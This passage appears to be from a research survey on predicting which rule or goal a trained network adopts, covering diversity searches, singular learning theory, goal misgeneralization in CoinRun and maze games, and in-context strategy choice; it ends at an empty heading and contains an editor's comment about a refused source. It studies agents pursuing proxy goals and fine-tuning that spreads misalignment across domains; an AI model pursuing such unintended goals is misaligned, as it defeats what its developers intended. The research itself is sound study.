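On Waterbirds, starting from pretrained weights raised D-BAT's accuracy in the worst-classified group from 25.3% to 59.1%, and that of the better DivDis head from 28.9% to 81.3%. The models had clearly learned different rules, but the score barely reflected this, falling only slightly, to 0.86, for both methods. Benoit and colleagues measured all these scores with networks trained from scratch. To predict what a pretrained network will adopt, a forecaster should retrain pretrained networks, because pretraining changes which rules are easy to learn.

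### One training set, two architectures

If the score predicts adoption, two architectures with different scores for the same rules should learn different things from the same data. Benoit and colleagues used this idea to construct cases in which D-BAT succeeds with one network and fails with another. They began with two discovered labelings of CIFAR-10, one that scored higher on an MLP and another that scored higher on ResNet18. Both scored higher than the human labeling. The training set was about 12,000 images on which all three labelings agree. Based on the adversarial splits, the researchers expected an ordinary MLP to adopt the first labeling and an ordinary ResNet18 the second.

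They then prepared two sets of about 24,000 unlabelled images. In one, the MLP's rule conflicts with the human labels on every image, and the ResNet's rule agrees with them on half. In the other, the two rules are swapped. The two conditions differ only in their unlabelled data.

As in the square example, D-BAT's second model should recover the human labels if the first model's rule always conflicts with them, and get only about 50% right if that rule agrees with them half the time. The second model's accuracy therefore gives indirect evidence about what the first one learned. The table shows D-BAT's accuracy with the MLP and in a repeat of the experiment with a vision transformer.

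| Pair of networks | Rule that always conflicts with the human labels | MLP or transformer | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and ResNet18 | the MLP's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| MLP and ResNet18 | the ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |
| Transformer and ResNet18 | the transformer's | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| Transformer and ResNet18 | the ResNet's | 68.1% | 79.0% |

Which architecture does better depends on the unlabelled data, as the researchers predicted. The MLP's low figures are close to the 50% that the argument implies. The transformer does better than expected in its unfavourable condition, so its first model may have followed the intended pattern less closely.

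Benoit and colleagues inferred adoption from this reversal and from the earlier adversarial splits, but they don't report how often each first model matched its expected rule. The way they constructed the labelings makes the result even less informative about the score as a forecast. After choosing the two discovered labelings, they trained an ordinary MLP and an ordinary ResNet18 on the shared training data, then replaced each labeling outside the training set with the corresponding network's answers.

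After this replacement, "the MLP's rule" meant whatever an ordinary MLP had learned. As long as MLPs with different seeds behave alike, a second MLP would tend to follow that rule whether or not the original scores had predicted anything. The replacement was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was to show that the best architecture depends on the unlabelled data. For forecasting, the useful number would be the share of labels that changed in this step. The smaller the share, the more closely the scores had identified in advance the rule that ordinary training adopted.

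### Later checks and language models

A recent experiment supports the basic contrast behind the score. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) describes groups of 20 convolutional networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 from a different random start. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on test images, while those that had to memorize random labels or random pixels disagreed clearly more. The experiment didn't compare two learnable rules, so it didn't test whether the score predicts which one a network adopts.

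*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reviews work in which disagreement between independently trained copies gave an accurate estimate of test error on familiar kinds of data. It adds that none of this work establishes when such copies will agree. The adversarial splits show that this estimate can fail when conditions change. Networks can agree closely and still get 80% of the human labels wrong, because they have all adopted the same unintended rule. Agreement between several runs is therefore evidence that the next run will behave similarly, but not that it will learn the intended goal.

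The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels in a related way. It has a pretrained language model label a dataset, then splits the data into parts. It trains the model on all but one part, uses the trained model to relabel the remaining part, and resolves any contradictions. After many rounds, the labels should be easy to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and similar ones have matched ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels.

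On CIFAR-10, by contrast, few of the human labelings closely resembled any that Atanov and colleagues' search found. Pretraining may account for part of this difference, since their search came closer to the human labelings when it started from pretrained image features. But the language-model method looks for correct labels where none exist yet, so it doesn't test which of two rules a model adopts when the training labels fit both.

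The closest test of that question in language models uses ease of learning instead of agreement. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model relies on a feature depends on how easily a classifier can extract the feature from the pretrained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for or against it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning on GPT-2.

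In one of their tasks, each prompt begins with a rating out of 10, sometimes with the word "review" in front. The model earns reward for continuing with positive text if the rating is above 6 and with negative text otherwise. In the fully ambiguous version, "review" appears exactly when the rating is above 6, so the model can earn reward by following either one. The researchers test the model on prompts that have either a rating above 6 or the word "review", but not both. High reward on these prompts means the model relies on the rating, and low reward suggests it relies on the word.

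To predict the outcome, Cruz and colleagues trained a classifier to detect each feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's labels with the classifier's help. A label takes 1 bit when the classifier is guessing between two options, but only about 0.014 bits once it gives the right answer a probability of 99%. Features that the classifier learns quickly therefore take few bits in total. As with the agreement score, the experimenter trains on each candidate's labels separately, and the labels have to cover inputs on which the candidates differ.

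Across the tasks, the model earned more reward on the separating prompts after ambiguous training when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the unintended one. Harder intended features also needed more evidence. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the model did well on prompts with only the unintended feature once such prompts made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, respectively. In most tasks, the extra evidence didn't reliably teach the model to respond to the intended feature when it appeared alone.

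This counts as a forecast because researchers can measure ease of extraction before fine-tuning begins. But Cruz and colleagues tested only small models, with one pair of features at a time, and they discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They also had to name both features in advance. A diversity search could in principle supply the candidate features, and its models could label the prompts needed to train the classifiers.

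## Fit to the training data and its trade-off with complexity

Most of the candidates discussed so far fit the training data equally well. In practice, one candidate may fit slightly better than the rest because of a few training examples, such as images of cows on sand or CoinRun levels with the coin in an unusual place. Whether training adopts that candidate depends on how large its advantage in fit is compared with its extra complexity, and on how much data the run uses.

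### Three meanings of "margin"

A candidate's margin of fit can mean its advantage in average training loss or reward. This measure can't distinguish candidates that all fit perfectly. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in every playthrough, so the margin between them is zero.

Classifiers that get every training label right can still differ in loss, because cross-entropy loss depends on confidence. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.010 per example, and one that gives it 99.9% has a loss of 0.001. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant greater than 1 raises the confidence without changing any answers, so a small difference in loss between two such classifiers may show only that one of them trained for longer.

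The difference becomes informative once the rules disagree on some training examples. A network that is 99% confident in a wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 on that example. One such mistake in 4,600 examples raises the average loss by about 0.001.

Margin can also mean the distance from a training example to a classifier's boundary, which is how far the example would have to move before the classifier's answer changed. For a linear classifier with weights w, this distance is |w·x|/‖w‖. If colour takes the values −1 and 1, shape takes the values −3 and 3, and both predict the label perfectly, then every example lies 1 unit from the colour rule's boundary and 3 units from the shape rule's. This margin can distinguish between rules that fit equally well, but it depends on the units in which each feature is measured. If shape were rescaled to take the values −0.5 and 0.5, the colour rule would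 have the larger margin.

The last meaning is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that a rule needs to reach a given loss. A linear classifier is 99% confident when its score is 4.6. To reach that score, the colour rule needs a weight of 4.6, and the shape rule needs only 1.5. In the linear case, this measure is equivalent to the distance margin, since the norm equals the score divided by the distance. In a deep network the two can differ, because the norm also depends on how the computation is divided among the layers. Weight decay favours a rule that needs a smaller norm, much as larger features were more available to the networks that Hermann and colleagues studied.

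A diversity search also produces a training loss for each candidate, but these losses don't measure how well ordinary training would fit the same rules. The search stops where the training loss and the diversity penalty balance, which is usually not where the training loss is lowest. For example, if a model has a single weight w, a training loss of w²/2, and a weighted penalty that falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in w, the total is lowest at w = 0.1, where the training loss is 0.005 instead of 0. The penalty causes all of that loss, because the rule itself can fit the data perfectly. D-BAT trains its first model without a penalty, so that model would tend to have the lowest training loss even if the other models' rules could fit the data equally well.

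### A formula for the trade-off

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a better fit trades off against complexity in Bayesian learning. It covers models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. For each solution, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy:

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n.$$

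Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the region with the lowest free energy F is the most probable.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines λ using the volume of nearby weight settings that have a loss within some small ε of a solution's loss. Halving ε shrinks this volume by a factor of 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting twice as close to the solution's loss. If there are two weights and both affect the loss, the settings within ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, and λ is 1. If only one affects the loss, they form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is ½. A solution with more freedom in its weights has a lower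 λ and counts as simpler.

The logarithm comes from the same volumes. With n examples, the posterior mostly covers parameter settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the λ ln n term. The penalty for complexity therefore grows slowly with the amount of data, while the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to it.

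Suppose the more complex of two rules fits better by 0.001 per example and its λ is larger by 2.

| Examples | Advantage in fit, 0.001n | Cost of complexity, 2 ln n | More probable rule | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 18.4 | simpler | about 4,500 to 1 |
| 19,800 | 19.8 | 19.8 | neither | even |
| 50,000 | 50 | 21.6 | better-fitting | about 2 trillion to 1 |

Every row uses the same rules and data source, and only the number of examples changes. A forecaster would need all three quantities to choose between the rules, even if they already knew which rule was simpler and which fitted better.

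When two rules have equal losses, only their complexity affects the odds, which favour the simpler rule by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 2 and 10,000 examples, the odds are 100 million to 1. With that many examples, odds as even as 70 to 30 require the two values of λ to be within about 0.09 of each other. If ordinary training followed the formula, a calibrated forecast for a task where runs with different seeds adopt different rules would need extremely precise estimates of λ.

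### What the formula assumes

The two-term formula is an approximation for large n. The full expression, given in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), also has a term in ln ln n and a remainder. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that all these terms can compete. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) includes a constant for each solution when it calculates where the preferred solution changes, and says that only experiments can show how large n must be for the formula to work. In the example above, a constant of 5 would move the crossover from 19,800 examples to about 14,100 if it favoured the complex rule, or to about 25,300 if it favoured the simple rule.

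The constant includes the prior, the probability of each weight setting before any training data. For a fine-tuned model, pretraining plays a similar role because it sets the starting point. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic tasks in which researchers varied how much of the pretraining data showed a misaligned variant of each task. They then trained the models on aligned behaviour, and finally for eight steps on the misaligned variant of a single task in a single domain. The pretraining mix had little effect on how far the misaligned behaviour spread to other domains for an easy task, but for a harder one the spread seemed to depend on exposure during pretraining. The same fine-tuning data can therefore generalize narrowly or broadly, depending on pretraining.

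A larger difficulty is that the theory describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas ordinary training follows one path from one set of starting weights. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason to expect in advance that methods like SGD prefer solutions with a low λ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the late stage of SGD and arrives at a long-run distribution related to the posterior but adjusted for how accessible each region of weights is. On that account, a simple solution could be rare in practice because training seldom reaches it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists the link between the theory and gradient descent as a central open question. Even n is ambiguous for SGD, since a run that makes 50 passes over 10,000 examples processes 500,000 examples, of which only 10,000 are different.

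Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, citing Mingard and colleagues. They tested one of its consequences on the parentheses task of Li and colleagues, where counting the brackets and checking their nesting both fit the training data perfectly. Since the two rules have equal loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. They estimated how each training string affects the λ of each rule, then gave more or less weight to strings that affect the two differently, many of which were almost nested or almost balanced. When they retrained networks on the reweighted data, the proportion that learned each rule shifted.

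This supports a role for λ in ordinary training, because the researchers used the theory to choose the change before they retrained. But they predicted only the direction of a shift, which is easier than predicting how many runs would adopt each rule on the original data. They also needed a trained example of each solution before they could measure anything.

### How much evidence an agent needs

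Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often the training levels must separate two goals before standard reinforcement learning adopts the intended one. They built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze with randomly placed walls.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels that don't distinguish the goals | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in the corner | about 10% |
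| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

In the third game, opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting them early wastes little time. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on detours. The division is approximate because the best route depends on the level's layout.

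The standard method was domain randomization, which draws every batch of levels from one fixed mixture. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and were then tested on 256 distinguishing levels. When the share was below the thresholds in the table, agents still did well on levels like most of those in training. On the distinguishing levels they earned little real reward but scored well on the proxy goal, so they had learned to play the game but with the wrong goal.

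Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they didn't try smaller shares. In two of these games, 2% would not have been enough. The thresholds also come from average returns over several seeds, which don't show how many agents adopted each goal.

Closeness of fit alone can't explain the thresholds. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the cheese, but in the main experiments the researchers marked the dish with six identical grids to encourage the agent to rely on it. When they used only one grid for the dish, standard training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made the agent much more likely to adopt the proxy. They make the dish easier to detect, but they don't change the levels or the rewards, so each goal fits the training data exactly as well as before.

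Longer training helped somewhat. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in Cheese on a Dish, standard agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares the improvement tailed off, and even 1.5 billion steps did not make standard training as robust as most regret-based methods after 200 million. The kind of distinguishing level mattered too. In a variant of Cheese in the Corner, the researchers moved the cheese only within a small square around the corner during training, then tested agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Standard agents did badly with every size of square.

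### Why regret-based training differs

Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. In standard training, a proxy that loses 0.6 in each distinguishing level loses only 0.0006 on average if such levels make up 0.1% of the mixture. Minimax-regret training instead uses an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the adversary fills half of training with distinguishing levels, the same proxy loses 0.3 on average.

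Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralization in their setting. When the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those in deployment. The guarantee doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training data, but it does require that the adversary can reach such levels and that the reward in them reflects the intended goal.

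Real training only approximates this ideal. The researchers tested two methods that each store and replay 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. PLR⊥ can store only levels drawn from the training mixture. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a rare one. Both methods estimated regret using either the best possible return in a level, computed by an algorithm, or the highest return the agent had achieved there.

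When 1% of levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, every regret-based method led agents to the cheese, while standard training did not. ACCEL with exactly computed returns was highly robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 0.001%. With returns estimated from experience, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce in that game, agents rarely achieve a high return by chance, so ACCEL underestimated how much better they could do.

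The main version of ACCEL could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and every method except the version with exact returns failed when distinguishing levels made up a small enough share of the training mixture. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. Another experiment used an adversary that minimizes the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, this adversary filled about 80% of its store with mazes that have no path to the cheese, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

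These results limit how well a forecast for one training method applies to another. Two developers could start with the same levels and rewards, but the one who used ACCEL might get a cheese-seeking agent while the other got a corner-seeking one. During training, the adversary also finds levels that separate the two goals, as a diversity search might, but it needs the true reward in those levels to correct the agent.

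### The same trade-off in stages of training

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by putting regret in place of loss. For a simple policy with higher regret and a complex one with lower regret, the preference changes at the number of episodes n* for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\text{difference in }\lambda}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

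This suggests how the share of levels that distinguish the goals might affect adoption. As an invented example, suppose going to the corner loses 0.5 in every distinguishing level, and seeking the cheese has a λ larger by 10. If 10% of levels distinguish the goals, the average regrets differ by 0.05 and the crossover comes after about 1,500 episodes. At 1% it comes after 19,800, and at 0.1% after about 248,000. A tenfold cut in the share requires roughly 13 times as much training, which fits the observation that longer training partly makes up for rarer evidence.

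Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In the run they present most fully, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was, which eventually took it to the corner but wasted steps against the walls. It then learned to head for the corner more directly and to pass through the cheese where possible. Only later did it go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

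The stages match the predicted move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, but they don't show that the formula can predict when a change will happen or which policy a run will end with. Elliott and colleagues state that nobody has yet worked out the precise relation between their posterior and the end points of SGD.

Two details would complicate a forecast. The estimate of λ for the first stage was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 seeds. With 10,000 episodes, a difference of 5.7 changes the free energy by about 52, which would outweigh any modest difference in fit. In every run, λ also fell gradually during the last stage although the policy hardly changed, so networks that behave alike can differ in λ. A model from a diversity search might behave just like an ordinarily trained one and still get a misleading complexity estimate, because the penalty led it to different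 weights.

### Predicting a transformer's strategy

The most successful quantitative test comes from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in three settings and compared the models' answers with those of two known strategies.

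In the simplest setting, the researchers created a fixed number of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. Each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one urn, and the transformer had to predict the next ball. A memorizing strategy works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. A generalizing strategy estimates the mix from the balls seen so far, so it also works for new urns. The other settings, linear regression and a classification task, each had a memorizing and a generalizing strategy too.

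The memorizing strategy almost always gives a lower training loss than the generalizing one, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. The transformers memorized when trained on few tasks and generalized when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they started close to the generalizing strategy and later moved towards memorizing, so the length of training determined which strategy best described them.

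To predict this, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the log odds of memorizing over generalizing as

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is the memorizing strategy's advantage in average loss. K is each strategy's complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry it out. The exponent a makes evidence accumulate more slowly, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. Unlike in the free-energy formula, the advantage in fit grows more slowly than the amount of data, and the complexity penalty doesn't grow with it.

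Without using the networks' weights, the researchers fitted only a, β and γ to the transformers' predictions at some stages of 11 training runs, then tested the formula on other stages and other numbers of tasks. Across 72 combinations of setting and network design, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for regression and matched 92% of their answers for classification. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97.

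Setting η to zero in the formula also gives a new prediction, the amount of training at which memorizing takes over. If a were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple that amount. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the takeover time would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The transformers mostly followed the predicted curve, but the last two measured points departed from it, which the researchers attribute to their learning-rate schedule. Wider networks memorized more and had a smaller fitted β, so a forecaster would need to recheck the complexity penalty before applying it to a larger model.

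This is closer to a forecast than an explanation after the fact, since the formula predicted results under conditions that the researchers had not used to fit it. However, they could fit it only because they had already trained transformers on the same kind of task. They evaluated the predictions on sequences from the training tasks and left new tasks to future work, but a forecast of goal misgeneralization concerns inputs that training did not cover.

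The probabilities in this model also describe the mix of strategies within a single transformer, rather than how often each strategy is adopted across seeds. A 70% probability of memorizing means that the transformer's predictions are a blend, with a weight of 70% on the memorizing strategy and 30% on the other. A forecaster who read the 70% as the share of seeds that memorize would wrongly expect two kinds of network instead of one.

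Two strategies were enough here because others soon became poor descriptions of the transformers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a related task where four are needed. The transformers predicted the next state in sequences where each state depends on the one before. They could memorize or generalize, and either way could use how often each state occurs or which state tends to follow which. With few training tasks, a network briefly used the cruder memorizing strategy before moving to the better one. A list with only the best strategy of each kind would have missed that stage.

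In all these experiments, the alternatives came from researchers, not from diversity-seeking training. Researchers designed the mazes around a known proxy, derived the two in-context strategies from the structure of the task, and took the two bracket rules from earlier work. This affects measurement as well as coverage, because Wurgaft and colleagues could compress the code for each strategy only after they had written it, and a diversity search returns trained weights instead of code.

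<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out the comparison of narrow and general misalignment by Soligo, Turner and co-authors that the brief asked for. The researcher's note says their 2026 paper was refused for this research and leaves open whether the refusal also covers their forum post on the same work, so I did not use the post. If it is allowed, the comparison can go in before "Predicting a transformer's strategy"; until then, later sections should not refer back to it. -->

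## Reward hypotheses and seed-to-seed variation in reinforcement learning

Armstrong and colleagues used a diversity search to produce alternative goals for an agent, and they knew of no earlier attempt to do this in reinforcement learning. Goals are harder to list than classification rules because an agent's goal shows only in its behaviour.

### Searching over rewards or policies

Researchers can search for different goals by looking for different reward functions, which score situations, or different policies, which choose actions. Different policies can pursue the same goal. If a target lies up and to the right in an open grid, an agent can go up first or right first and reach it in the same number of steps. Under a penalty on similar actions, these two routes would count as two candidates. Searching over rewards avoids this problem, but researchers must still train an agent on each reward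 to find out how it would behave.

Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point to a distinction from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher infers a reward from behaviour. Some differences between rewards never change the best policy. For example, their CoinRun agents earned 10 points for the coin, while those of Armstrong and colleagues earned 1. Other differences matter only in certain situations, such as levels where the coin isn't at the right end. A useful search has to penalize hypotheses that agree in those situations, and ignore differences that never affect the best policy.

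For the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, the 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists three goals that might have worked about equally well in training: collect shields and apples, collect shields only while monsters exist, or collect exactly five shields and then apples. Its two contributors guess that training favours the simplest goal and suggest training a few hundred networks to check, but they didn't run the experiment.

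A policy may also match no reward on the list. In CoinRun, the critic assigned the highest value to the wall, but the policy ran straight through it, so a reward inferred from the critic would have predicted the wrong stopping place. "Go right" doesn't fully describe the behavior either. Even when every training level had the coin at the end, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed a moved coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may still have attracted them a little. Some reward function can explain almost any policy, so the practical question is whether one simple enough to list explains the policy well.

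### Two reward hypotheses for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. They then used their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to search for alternative rewards.

The search used images of the game. Each image combined the last two frames, to show movement, with a bar across the top whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action. The training levels supplied examples with and without a reward. The ACE agent then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. This produced at most 2,500 images, none with reward information.

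From these images and the original training data, ACE produced two reward functions. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right end and R₁ to getting the coin. The researchers used them to make two agents. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of R₀ and R₁. For the other agent, a person would look at one high-scoring image for each reward function and choose the function whose image showed the intended outcome. With R₁ chosen this way, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using R₁'s estimates as its reward.

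| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Agent trained on both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent trained on the reward a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline scores so well because the coin often lies in its path. It moves right, jumps right or moves down to the right at random, so it is bad at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent's extra 3.63 points could therefore come entirely from surviving longer. Individual levels support this explanation. In one, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. A skilled agent that can't see the coin would be a fairer baseline, and Langosco and colleagues used something close to that.

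With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error in each score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of levels can't explain the differences. The training seed might explain part of them, but the researchers don't report how much scores vary between seeds.

### The CoinRun result as a forecast

The list included "go right", the goal that the standard agent appeared to follow. This is the most direct published evidence that a diversity search over rewards can cover an agent's adopted goal, but it comes from two hypotheses in one game. The researchers do not report training an agent on R₀ alone. Comparing such an agent with the standard one on each level would have tested whether R₀ predicted the standard agent's behaviour or only resembled a verbal description of it.

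They also knew in advance which feature would separate the goals, because Langosco and colleagues had already shown that moving the coin did so. The 50 new levels moved the coin. If they had changed the wall instead, the search could have found "go right" and "go to the wall", with no hypothesis about the coin. A forecaster facing an unfamiliar task wouldn't know which feature to vary.

The procedure did not rank R₀ above R₁. The person's choice identifies the intended goal, not the one a standard run adopts. Without other information, a forecaster might have given each goal a 50% probability, although standard agents consistently went to the right.

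Fortune (2023) reported that the ACE agent tests which hypothesis best explains the new data. In the paper, however, a person chooses the hypothesis, and the new levels contain no rewards that could favour either one. Armstrong told Fortune that he had seen good progress even with half of the 50 examples.

The method was proprietary at the time, so other researchers couldn't examine it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a patent-pending version for binary image and text classifiers. This version trains several classifiers together on the labelled data and assumes a minimum mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which they should disagree. For two rules, the mix rate is 1 minus the spurious ratio.

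Suppose a batch has 100 unlabelled images and the assumed mix rate is 10%. The algorithm finds the five images most likely to get a 0 from the first classifier and a 1 from the second, and trains both classifiers to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the five images most likely to get the opposite answers. The remaining images add no penalty, so the classifiers can agree on them, whereas D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image.

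In tests on six datasets, a version that assumed a rate of 0.1 outperformed D-BAT and DivDis when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. A version that assumed 0.5 did best at true rates of 0.5 and above, but did badly at lower rates. The list of candidates therefore still depends on a guess about the unlabelled data.

ACE might help a forecaster because it starts from disagreements that already exist between jointly trained classifiers. But Daniels and colleagues designed it to separate human concepts and avoid blends of them. They note that when neither concept is much easier to learn, an ordinary classifier's boundary tends to cut through the groups of inputs where the concepts disagree. ACE moves the boundary away from that position. If standard training adopts a blend, ACE may remove the hypothesis the forecaster needs.

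No independent group appears to have repeated the CoinRun reward search. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same game and describes agents that ignore a moved coin, which supports the claim that standard agents misgeneralize. However, it tests whether agents can avoid this failure by asking an expert for help, and doesn't test the search for alternative rewards.

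### Which proxy won in other games

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in three maze games, each with a different ambiguity.

| Training levels | New levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner and ignored the cheese |
| Goal is a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
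| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the first maze game, they also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In the game with keys, a corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys the agent already held, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. "Collect keys" therefore describes its behaviour better than any goal that mentions opening chests efficiently.

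The researchers expected training to favour proxies that are easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. Keys provide more frequent feedback, since an agent finds many of them on the way to opening chests. But the researchers offered this as a possible explanation after seeing the behaviour, and they didn't measure how easy each goal was to learn.

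In the second maze game, the line appears in random places, so location gives no cue and the agent has to choose between colour and shape. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. A larger study of the same choice shows that "colour" is not a safe forecast, even though this result was consistent across seeds.

### Colour against shape in over 1,000 agents

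Ramanauskas and Şimşek began by checking what the agents could see. The game reduces each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of levels, this made lines completely invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. An agent that seemed to prefer the gem may not have seen the line. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

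They redesigned the game to remove these problems. The new objects had pure colours, every maze measured 5 × 5 squares, and no maze had dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They then trained over 1,000 agents in several versions of the game and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

The tests measured skill and preference separately. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while an agent that moves at random takes about 96. Preference is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. Even an agent that cares only about the line sometimes steps on the other object by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the researchers made the other object invisible, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

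The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. They differed only in their seeds, which set the initial weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most chose the gem, and some capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, a difference that had not shown up in the first test.

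The cause appears to be how the game encodes colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it with either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem or a green line but not a red line. It will therefore choose the gem over a red line without having any concept of yellow.

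Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second, which fits the account but leaves nearly half unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

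In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red grid. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had just one grid to rely on. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, which the researchers could not explain. The choice of colour grid therefore explains some of the variation between seeds well, but it doesn't fully explain what the agents learned.

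These results undermine "colour" as a forecast in two ways. An agent that relies on one colour grid treats some colours that a person could tell apart as identical, so "colour" is a poor guide to its behaviour on new objects. The same training procedure also produces different preferences from different seeds. A useful forecast would give the share of seeds that rely mainly on red, mainly on green, on both or on something else, and what each kind of agent will do in a particular test.

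### How many runs it takes to see a rare goal

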